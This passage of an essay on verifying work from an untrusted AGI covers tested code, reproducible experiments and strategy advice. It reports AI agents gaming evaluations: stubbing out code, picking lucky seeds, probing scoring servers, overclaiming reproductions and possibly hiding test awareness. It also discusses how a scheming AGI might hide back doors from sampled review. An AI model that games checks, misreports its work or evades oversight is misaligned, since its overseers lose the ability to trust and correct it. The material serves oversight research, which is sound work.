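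Some gaming of tests may go unnoticed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have been worse at recognising tests, which would make its good behaviour in them more reliable evidence. But the same drop would appear if the model still recognised tests and had stopped mentioning it.

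An operator can prevent the crudest cheating by keeping the tests on a machine the AGI can't reach and by never showing it some of them. The AGI can't write a program that stores the answers to tests it hasn't seen. But hidden tests still cover only a sample of possible inputs, so they are unlikely to catch a fault that only one rare input triggers.

### Rewriting Bun with an existing test suite

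The most impressive case for tested code so far is the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig in May 2026. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

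Bun already had a large test suite written in a third language, so the tests could run on the Rust version unchanged. On one type of computer, the suite has over 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. None of the agents' first translation worked. The agents then went through the failures, and within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and adopted the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer.

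The job suited this method unusually well. The standard for success existed before the agents started, so they had no part in choosing it. The old program also showed what the new one should do with any input, including inputs that no test covered.

When Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they took shortcuts, replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the shortcuts stopped within a few hours.

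After all the tests had passed, people still found 19 things the new version had broken, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. One came from a temporary number that an agent had put in, with a comment saying that a later stage would replace it. Nobody did, and the limit on how many long file names Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Evidently no test involved a project that large, but some users had one. This fault was accidental, and although it affected only rare inputs, someone ran into it in practice. A deliberate fault might have been triggered only by one particular file name, which would have made it harder to find this way.

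Another fault came from a line that added a file to a list inside a debug-only check. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so that version never added the file, while the debugging version worked correctly. An operator should therefore test the exact program that people will run.

Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of one of its models. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked independently and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices as part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When he checked, in July, it hadn't yet appeared in a regular Bun release.

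The developers of the Ladybird web browser made a similar choice when they began their AI-assisted move to Rust with the browser's JavaScript engine, Willison reports. Ladybird's lead developer, Andreas Kling, says the parts they started with were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests.

The hospital operator could copy this approach for anything the old database software already does. She could run the old and new versions side by side for a month and investigate every difference. If she also wants the new software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, she can't use the old version to check how well it does that.

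### When nobody has time to read the code

Each change to Bun went through at least two AI reviewers, and Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old. He couldn't have read all of it, because the final change added about a million lines, which would take one person more than a year of full-time work at 400 lines an hour. The AI reviewers caught many bugs, but they were copies of Claude, which also wrote the code, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

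Ordinary companies have the same shortage of readers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached that goal in the tenth month, and by then AI had written about 90% of its changes.

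The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, and the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Because the total number of changes grew so much, reviewers still commented on more of them than before. But if the shares and the growth cover the same period, about nine times as many changes went through with no human review (32% of 3.1, compared with 11% of 1).

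The quality of the code doesn't seem to have suffered. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly encouraging evidence about honest mistakes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. They would also miss a back door, because nobody undoes a change that appears to work. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

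Some firms have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written code, quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The study also finds that AI-written code can tire reviewers, who then read it superficially or skip it.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. That is sensible when whoever writes the code is honest, but an untrusted AGI that knew the rule would know where to put a back door. The operator should therefore have people read every change that involves passwords or permissions, plus a random sample of the rest.

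Suppose she carefully reads a random 21% of the other changes, and a careful reader finds a well-hidden back door half the time. If there is a single back door, she has only about a 10% chance of finding it. If the AGI needed ten separate back doors, she would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one, which would be enough reason to stop using the system and recheck all its earlier work.

Random reading therefore protects her much better against a plan that needs many faults than against a plan that needs only one. If one back door in a program could do severe damage, she should keep that program off the AGI's early list, even if its test suite is excellent, unless she can also get a proof of the property that matters.

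## Reproducible experiments and what repeating them shows

Other people can repeat an experiment, though no proof-checking kernel can verify it. How much the operator learns depends on which parts of the experiment those people repeat.

Suppose the AGI runs the experiment on honesty. It trains one copy of a small language model with the usual method and another with a new method, then tests each on 1,000 questions. It reports 700 honest answers from the first model and 740 from the second. Training and testing cost $100 per model. (These figures and the other costs in this example are invented.)

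### Four checks on one experiment

The cheapest check is to *rerun* the AGI's code on the same data, for $200. If the operator also keeps the random choices in training the same, she should get 700 and 740 again. A rerun exposes numbers that the AGI made up or took from a different version of the code, and it works best on a clean machine. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published science, deletes everything an agent's program has produced, disconnects the machine from the internet, and counts only the results that appear when the program runs again.

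Human researchers' work often fails even this check. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers from their published code and data. The attempt succeeded for only 25% of them. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), more than half of such attempts fail in some fields.

A rerun also repeats any mistake in the code. Suppose the scoring program counts a blank answer as honest, and the new method makes the model leave more blanks. The rerun will give 740 again. An engineer who hasn't seen the code can catch this by *rebuilding* the experiment from the AGI's written description. A week of her time might cost $4,000. Her scoring program probably wouldn't reward blanks, so the gap would shrink or disappear. She would also find out whether the description left out a step the result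 depends on.

But she would still be using the same 1,000 questions. If some of them had leaked into the new method's training data, her result would be too high as well. The next check is to repeat the experiment on *fresh data*. Writing 1,000 new questions at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, and the writers have to keep them away from the AGI. If the gap came from leaked questions, or from luck in which questions the AGI used, it will probably disappear.

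Even a gap that survives all this may not mean the model has become more honest. The new method might have taught it to answer "I'm not sure" whenever a question looks hard, even when it knows the answer, and the test might count that as honest. To check what the result means, someone who understands honesty in language models has to read the answers, think of other explanations and design experiments to tell them apart. This could take an afternoon or a year, with no clear point at which it is finished.

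### The number and the choices behind it

Experiments fall between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Anyone with $200 can confirm the 740, but the AGI also chose the honesty test, the method to compare against and the runs to report, and reasonable experts could disagree about each choice. If the AGI spent fifty runs tuning the new method and none tuning the old one, the comparison is unfair, even though a rerun will confirm both numbers.

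Such choices can vary a lot between honest researchers. Earlier, 73 research teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, over twenty runs. Codex's methods varied about as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code's varied considerably more. The agents' conclusions broadly agreed with the teams', which is reassuring, but an agent aiming for a particular answer could have searched the defensible analyses for one that produced it.

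The study points out that researchers can't observe traits like partisanship directly, so they have several reasonable ways to measure them. Honesty in a language model has the same problem, and judging what many experiments on it show together is even harder.

### Selective reporting

An experimenter can mislead people without inventing a single number, by running many experiments and reporting only the ones that worked. Researchers often call an improvement *significant* if a useless method would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gap of about 3.4 percentage points is enough, so the AGI's 4 points qualify. Now suppose the AGI had tried 20 new methods, all of them useless. The chance that at least one would look significant is

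1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

With 100 useless methods, the chance is over 99%, and the computing would cost only about $10,000. The AGI could get a similar effect by training one method many times with different *random seeds* (the numbers that determine the random choices in training) and reporting only the best run. The operator can't detect this by rerunning the reported experiment, because the rerun would give the same result.

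One remedy is *held-out data*, which the AGI never sees. If the operator tests the reported method once on new questions, a useless method has a 5% chance of looking significant again, so the overall risk falls from 64% to about 3%. Each reuse of the new questions weakens this protection. If the AGI can submit all 20 methods and see each score on them, the risk goes back to 64%.

The operator can also require a plan that fixes the method, the test, the comparison and the number of runs before the AGI sees any results. An AGI might secretly run the experiment first and then write a plan to fit the results. A journal editor can't easily rule this out with human authors, but the operator provides the AGI's computers, so she can compare the computing it used with the runs it declared.

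Finally, other people can rerun the experiment with new seeds. They have to report every outcome, because otherwise they would be selecting which results to report, as the AGI might have.

Picking the best of many results also exaggerates how well a working method performs. If the AGI tests 150 equally good methods, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer will look about 5 points better than it is.

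### Agents that improve a score

AI agents already do research of this kind, and they already game it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that the training recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. If it gets 75% right after training on the weak model's answers, the score is

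(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, with a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents had far more working time and could invent new methods, so the comparison wasn't equal.

A remote server held the correct answers and scored each attempt, so checking took no human effort. But the agents found ways around the problem. They trained with many seeds and kept the luckiest model. They worked out the correct answer to a question by changing their answer and watching whether the score went up. On a maths version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could ignore the weak model. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found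 new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

People had to recognise the tricks and find out how well the legitimate methods worked on other tasks. The best method also worked on maths and coding data, while another worked on maths but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect their own implementation was at fault. They also report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have.

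A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more safeguards. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel to raise the scores on three to five tests, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

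Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code. For each of the ten faults, one additional test stayed hidden from the agents throughout, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The improvements also held on larger models. In a separate trial where the agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests using several tests mattered.

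For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

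The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which is the simplest form of selective reporting. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating that the AI monitors noticed became a reported method.

Here, too, the scores were easy to check. The work still required experts, first to choose tests worth improving on and afterwards to judge what the improvements would mean in a deployed model. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies, and measured damage to general abilities only in maths, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

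An operator could reasonably give an untrusted AGI this sort of search early on, as long as people she trusts choose the tests and keep the final data out of its reach. Finding out whether a method makes models more honest is a larger job, because the AGI would also decide what counts as an answer.

### Agents that have to answer a question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that larger job. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a prediction model's input data have changed in character. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. An author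 of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Rerunning the experiments might well have reproduced both papers' results.

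Their faults came from the agents' choices, such as testing ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropping them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Repeating the failed tests would confirm that they failed, but it wouldn't show whether a different signal would have worked.

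The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the reviewer could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected anything.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults, but newer models may do better. The effort needed to check the work seems less likely to change. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and an operator with a new question may not find anyone who has spent that long on it.

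### Using AI to repeat experiments

Much of the cost of repeating a computer experiment is human labour, so AI agents could make it much cheaper. They are already very good at rerunning code that works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 100% on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing results from published code, and that the next four scored 97.4%. But the original CORE-Bench left out papers whose results nobody could reproduce.

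*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, chosen without requiring that their code had been shown to work. Each agent tried to reproduce one main result per paper, and success depended heavily on what had been released with the paper.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
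| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

An attempt cost about $12 on average, far less than a week of an engineer's time. But in 58 of the 73 successful attempts, the agent ran the paper's own main program. The agents were therefore best at rerunning, which catches the fewest errors, and worst at rebuilding. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, one researcher tried to rebuild 255 papers and succeeded with 162, or about 64%. The two sets of papers are different, so this allows only a rough comparison between people and agents. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and those models might have done better.

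With success rates this low, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a result. Suppose the operator thinks an experiment has an 80% chance of being sound, and her agent reproduces 41% of sound results and 2% of unsound ones. Her confidence should rise to about 99% if the agent succeeds, but fall only to about 71% if it fails, because it also fails to reproduce most sound results.

She also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of whether it succeeded. In the same study, the agent MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but a separate AI auditor that examined the logs confirmed only 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19, but the auditor confirmed 27.

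Stronger models still struggle outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* covers 93 experiments in fields such as chemistry, optics and robotics. Wu and colleagues found that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced only 14% of them. It earned about 73% of the marks for setting up the experiments and 69% for running them, but only 53% for showing that the results supported the original paper's claim. For 71 of the 93 experiments, no agent managed a full reproduction.

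In the largest effort so far, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another AI conference, ICML 2026, in 19 days. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants fully reproduced 266 papers, and that at least one team contradicted or disputed a claim in 23% of the papers. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. Someone then has to work out which team was right, which takes more skill than running the code.

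An operator shouldn't use the same AGI to repeat its own experiments, since it could hide the same flaw again. An older model she has more reason to trust would be better, although it may fail more often. If the result matters, she should also pay to have the experiment rebuilt.

### Laboratory and field work

All these studies used experiments that run entirely on computers, where a repeat can take hours or days. Suppose instead that the AGI analyses a hospital's records and reports that a new cleaning routine halves infections. The operator can rerun the analysis in minutes, but collecting fresh data would require trying the routine on other wards for perhaps six months, and more computers wouldn't shorten the wait. If the repeat fails, the claim may be wrong, or the new wards may differ from the old ones in some way that affects the result. Some events, such as a particular outbreak, can't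 be repeated at all.

Slow experiments do have one advantage with an untrusted AGI, because other people can collect the data. If nurses record the infections and a laboratory tests the samples, the AGI can't invent the results, though it may still choose a misleading design or analysis. It also can't run twenty trials in secret and report the best one.

The check itself can be dangerous, as it can be with some software. For example, if the AGI has designed a new microbe, a laboratory may have to grow it to confirm what it does.

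Repeating experiments corrects mistakes much faster in some fields than in others. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where ideas are often easy to test, with psychology, where they are harder to confirm and errors last longer. Even physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up.

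Simulations can shorten the wait, and *PAPERBENCHX* uses them to test agents on antennas and chemistry without a laboratory. But matching the published figures for an antenna in simulation shows only that the calculation is repeatable. Someone still has to build the antenna to find out whether the calculation describes it accurately.

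## Strategy advice and conceptual research, where checking is no longer cheap

Engineers can check a simulated antenna design by building the antenna and testing it. Most strategy advice has no comparable test, and neither does a philosophical argument about what would make an AI honest. People can study and debate such work, but they have to decide whether to use it without a known answer to check it against.

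### Three kinds of domain

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. The easiest research to judge aims to improve a number. For example, AI developers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, then check whether a change to the model improves that measurement. The agents that searched for better ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision were doing this kind of research.

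The next group is *normal science*, such as physics, biology and much alignment research. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its results and what to test next. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have made clear progress on them and often eventually agree. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which test ideas against data, and formal methods, which let people check the mathematics. Fields with less of either tend to struggle. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

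*Conceptual research* can't rely on either. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. A forecast about 2040 will turn out right or wrong, but too late to help anyone judge it. Disagreements in these fields are common and long-lasting. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment. Yudkowsky considers both of them honest, and asks how people would manage with an adviser that might be lying.

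Carlsmith counts overall strategies and safety cases as conceptual research, so the operator's fourth job, advice on releasing a language model, belongs here.

### Relativity was testable

By this definition, whether research is conceptual depends on the tools available for evaluating it, not on how much original thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research.

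Conceptual research can become experimental as models improve. When researchers first proposed debate between AIs as a way to help human judges, in 2018, they could do little more than reason about it, but today's models are good enough for experiments. An operator who puts off a conceptual task may therefore be able to test the answer later.

Turning an idea into mathematics only partly solves the problem of checking it. A proof checker can't confirm that a formal definition of honesty captures what people mean by the word, and Carlsmith regards that question as conceptual.

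A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal after releasing it. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers. But the commenter believes that the lower figure measures how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between the cells, and that the researchers had assumed reabsorption cleared it. Noticing this takes conceptual thought, and a scientist who only repeated the measurements would probably attribute the discrepancy to biology being messy.

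Carlsmith agrees that science is full of conceptual thinking, but he answers that once someone suggests an explanation, other people can probably test it. The commenter isn't satisfied, because a reader can usually verify something an AI says a paper has missed, but can't verify the AI's report that nothing is missing.

I think the definition works for claims that someone has made, but a test protects an operator only against the errors that someone thinks to test for. A scheming AGI could do a lot of damage by noticing a mistaken assumption in the operator's research and keeping quiet about it.

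Another commenter would drop the three groups and rank work by how hard it is to verify. Carlsmith accepts that this ranking is what matters in the end, but thinks people still need to know what makes some tasks harder to verify than others.

### Why some outputs are hard to check

At least five things can make a check expensive or impossible, and they have different remedies.

Some work, such as designing the hospital's new logo, has no agreed specification. Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of writing a good document about a company's culture. The company could judge the document by its effect on profit, but it would have to wait to see that effect.

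Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, argues that the only way to evaluate long-term wisdom is to let an agent make a decision and see, years later, whether it advanced the agent's goals. Developers can't train a system on results they don't have, so the first AGI might be much better at engineering than at strategy. A commenter replies that people learn wisdom mostly from other people's successes and failures, which an AGI can also read about. Knight Lee accepts the point but suspects that those stories are a biased sample, because people pass on the ones that are surprising or fit their beliefs. Whoever is right, developers would still have to wait years to see whether an AGI's long-term plan worked.

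The reviewer may also lack the expertise to check the work. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the evaluation divided into small tasks and AIs debating the difficult points for them. He suggests that professional string theorists might do no better if an AI's work went far enough beyond their own.

Griffin calls a task "unsafe to verify" when the only direct test is dangerous. He describes a trade-off between directness and safety in testing. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test, but if the drug is harmful, they may die before anyone finds out. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a patient would. Drug developers can move from the safe test to the direct one in small steps. Griffin thinks alignment may have no test that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, since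 nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence and then correct its design after a catastrophe.

Carlsmith argues that people can still learn a lot without the dangerous test. He doesn't need to hand Bob a butcher's knife to be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. That is a fair reply for most people, but the confidence comes from watching how Bob behaves, and someone planning a stabbing would take care to behave well beforehand.

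Finally, a verdict may rest on many pieces of evidence that are not independent. Suppose a hospital reads twenty favourable reviews of a database company. It could confirm that each came from a real customer and still not learn that all twenty customers had relied on the same consultant's report, so it could overestimate how much evidence the reviews provide together.

### One piece of advice

The operator's release decision has all five problems. Suppose the AGI advises her to release the new model in March, with monitoring for misuse, instead of waiting until autumn for another round of tests. It supports this advice with a forty-page memo that cites ten studies it ran itself.

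The operator, her finance director and a regulator could agree on every fact in the memo and still disagree about whether the release is worth the risk. They can narrow the disagreement by writing down their requirements beforehand, such as a maximum rate of lying on a test chosen by outsiders. That makes part of the question checkable, but somebody still has to decide what the maximum should be.

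If serious misuse takes a year to come to light, an April without incidents is weak evidence that the release was safe. She will also never see what would have happened if she had waited until autumn. Releasing the model to a hundred customers first would give her some results sooner, and she could withdraw it if they were bad. But those customers may not include the one who would misuse it.

The memo draws on machine learning, computer security, law and the likely plans of rival companies. She can hire a specialist to check each part. It is harder to find someone who can judge how the parts fit together, and the flaw in a bad recommendation might lie there.

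Releasing the model is the most direct test of the claim that it won't help anyone cause serious harm. Testing it in an isolated laboratory is safer, but a model that recognises the laboratory may behave differently there.

The ten studies may all assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Outside engineers could rerun every study and get the same results without noticing that all ten would fail if that assumption were false.

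More money would help most with expertise. A small release she can reverse would help with the delay and some of the danger. Of these problems, she is most likely to overlook the shared assumption, because each study would look fine on its own.

### Wrong answers without a saboteur

So far the operator has mostly had to worry about an AGI that means harm. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan to have each generation of AI agents help people decide whether the next is safe could fail even without any scheming.

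The paper is about one way the plan could fail, in which the researchers don't make the next agent safe but believe they have. It sets aside two others, in which an agent sabotages the research or the researchers know they have failed.

Safety assessments could be wrong because each one depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's judgement errs in a consistent direction. Adding more reviewers does little to correct this if they are all impressed by the same kind of flawed argument.

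Bowkis and colleagues consider two such tasks especially important. One is deciding how much people can infer from a measurement, such as a score on an honesty test, about the thing they care about. The other is combining many related results into one estimate.

At first, people would make most of these judgements themselves. Later, the agents would propose new measurements and write more of the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. The human researchers would be more like a funding body reading reports on its grants. If an agent proposed a flawed measure of honesty, every later project that tried to improve the score would inherit the flaw.

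Human researchers make mistakes as well, so the argument needs AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this:

- Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- Some mistakes won't resemble human ones, like the file name "scheming_test.py". A model might also recognise from subtler clues in the writing that an AI wrote a test, and behave differently as a result.
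- Agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes as one another.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes links between results harder to trace.
- Some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

Training a system on the mistakes reviewers catch can make its work seem to improve much more than it has. Suppose the work contains 100 mistakes, and reviewers catch 90% of one half and 10% of the other, so they catch 50 and miss 50. If training removes exactly the mistakes they caught, 50 remain, but 45 of these are of the kind reviewers rarely notice. Equally good reviewers looking at similar new work will then catch about 9 and miss 41. Judging by what they catch, the work has become more than five times as reliable, although the number of mistakes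 they miss has fallen by less than a fifth.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in safety research this correction may come too late, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

This argument is about what could happen, and nobody has measured how often AI-written safety research contains such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of current models' errors are still fairly easy to catch. The two rejected conference papers fit that description, though the human graders who easily found their faults had spent months on the same questions.

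If the argument is right, proof that an operator's AGI isn't scheming would not be enough to justify handing over fuzzy tasks. It would rule out deliberate sabotage, but she would still need some reason to believe that the AGI's judgement is good on questions where hers is not.

### Ten studies that fail together

Suppose each of the ten studies in the release memo has a 10% chance of wrongly making a dangerous model look safe. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten mislead her is

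0.1^10 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Now suppose they share an assumption that fails 5% of the time, and that all ten mislead her whenever it does. The chance that all ten mislead her is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher.

The difference is hard to see from the studies themselves. In the second case, each study could still mislead her 10% of the time, with half of its failures coming from the shared assumption and half from its own faults. Anyone who measured the error rate of a single study would get 10% in both cases.

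To see what this does to her conclusion, suppose she began with a 20% suspicion that the model was dangerous, and that a safe model would pass all ten studies. If she treats the studies as independent, ten passes should lower her suspicion to about one in 40 billion. If they share the assumption, it should be about 1.2%:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 0.012.

A company might reasonably release a model at the first figure and hold it back at the second.

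Ten more studies with the same assumption would hardly change the 5% chance that all her evidence misleads her. One study without that assumption, and with an independent 10% chance of misleading her, would cut it to about 0.5%. She should therefore spend her money on a different kind of evidence, if she can identify one.

Tracing how the AGI's results are linked may be difficult. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all depend on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. They also warn that a group of results can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose two studies each mislead half the time, independently, and a third misleads exactly when one of the first two does but not both. Any two of the three are independent, but knowing whether two of them mislead is enough to work out whether the third does. The operator could ask the AGI to pick a few key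 studies so that she has fewer links to trace, but then she has to trust its choice.

Using several AI systems may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data barely changed the models' correlation.

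A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent forecasters that n equally good ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.3. At r = 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

Newer or better models won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference in shared error between models of the same family and others. On three of its four sets of questions, averaging 14 or 15 models reduced their shared error by at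 most about 4%, whereas it would have reduced independent errors by roughly three quarters.

Forecasts and rough estimates differ from safety studies, and the link could be weaker for AI systems that run experiments and see the results. But release advice is partly a forecast, so an operator who gets the same answer from three AI advisers shouldn't be much more confident than after hearing the first.

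### Why approval is a weak check

When no proof, test or experiment can check a piece of advice, the person who asked for it often judges it by whether they find it convincing, and a capable AI can influence that directly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for a set position, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. They could prepare and compete for cash prizes.

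In the first two experiments, a conversation with an AI moved people about 14 points more towards its position than a chat about something neutral did. The debaters were clearly less persuasive, even after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
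| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | |

The limited AI did about as well as the coached debaters, which suggests the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. The limit reduced the factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how much people changed their views, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

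In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

People could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information, which is the most worrying result for an operator. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. If the operator's approval works in the same way, it is very weak evidence that the advice is sound.

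There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to the release memo. The participants were members of the public taking an online survey, with little at stake and no instructions to look for faults. A specialist who has a week to attack the memo should do much better. The AI was also instructed to persuade, as an honest adviser would not be. The effect also faded, from about 13 points to 2 among people who answered again five to ten months later, but that helps little if an operator releases the model the week she reads the memo.

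Given these results, the operator could also limit the AGI to one page with a dozen claims, and have someone check each claim before she reads the recommendation. Forty pages would take much more work to check, and may also be more convincing. The limit wouldn't remove the problem, since the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion, and a page of true claims can leave out the most important one.

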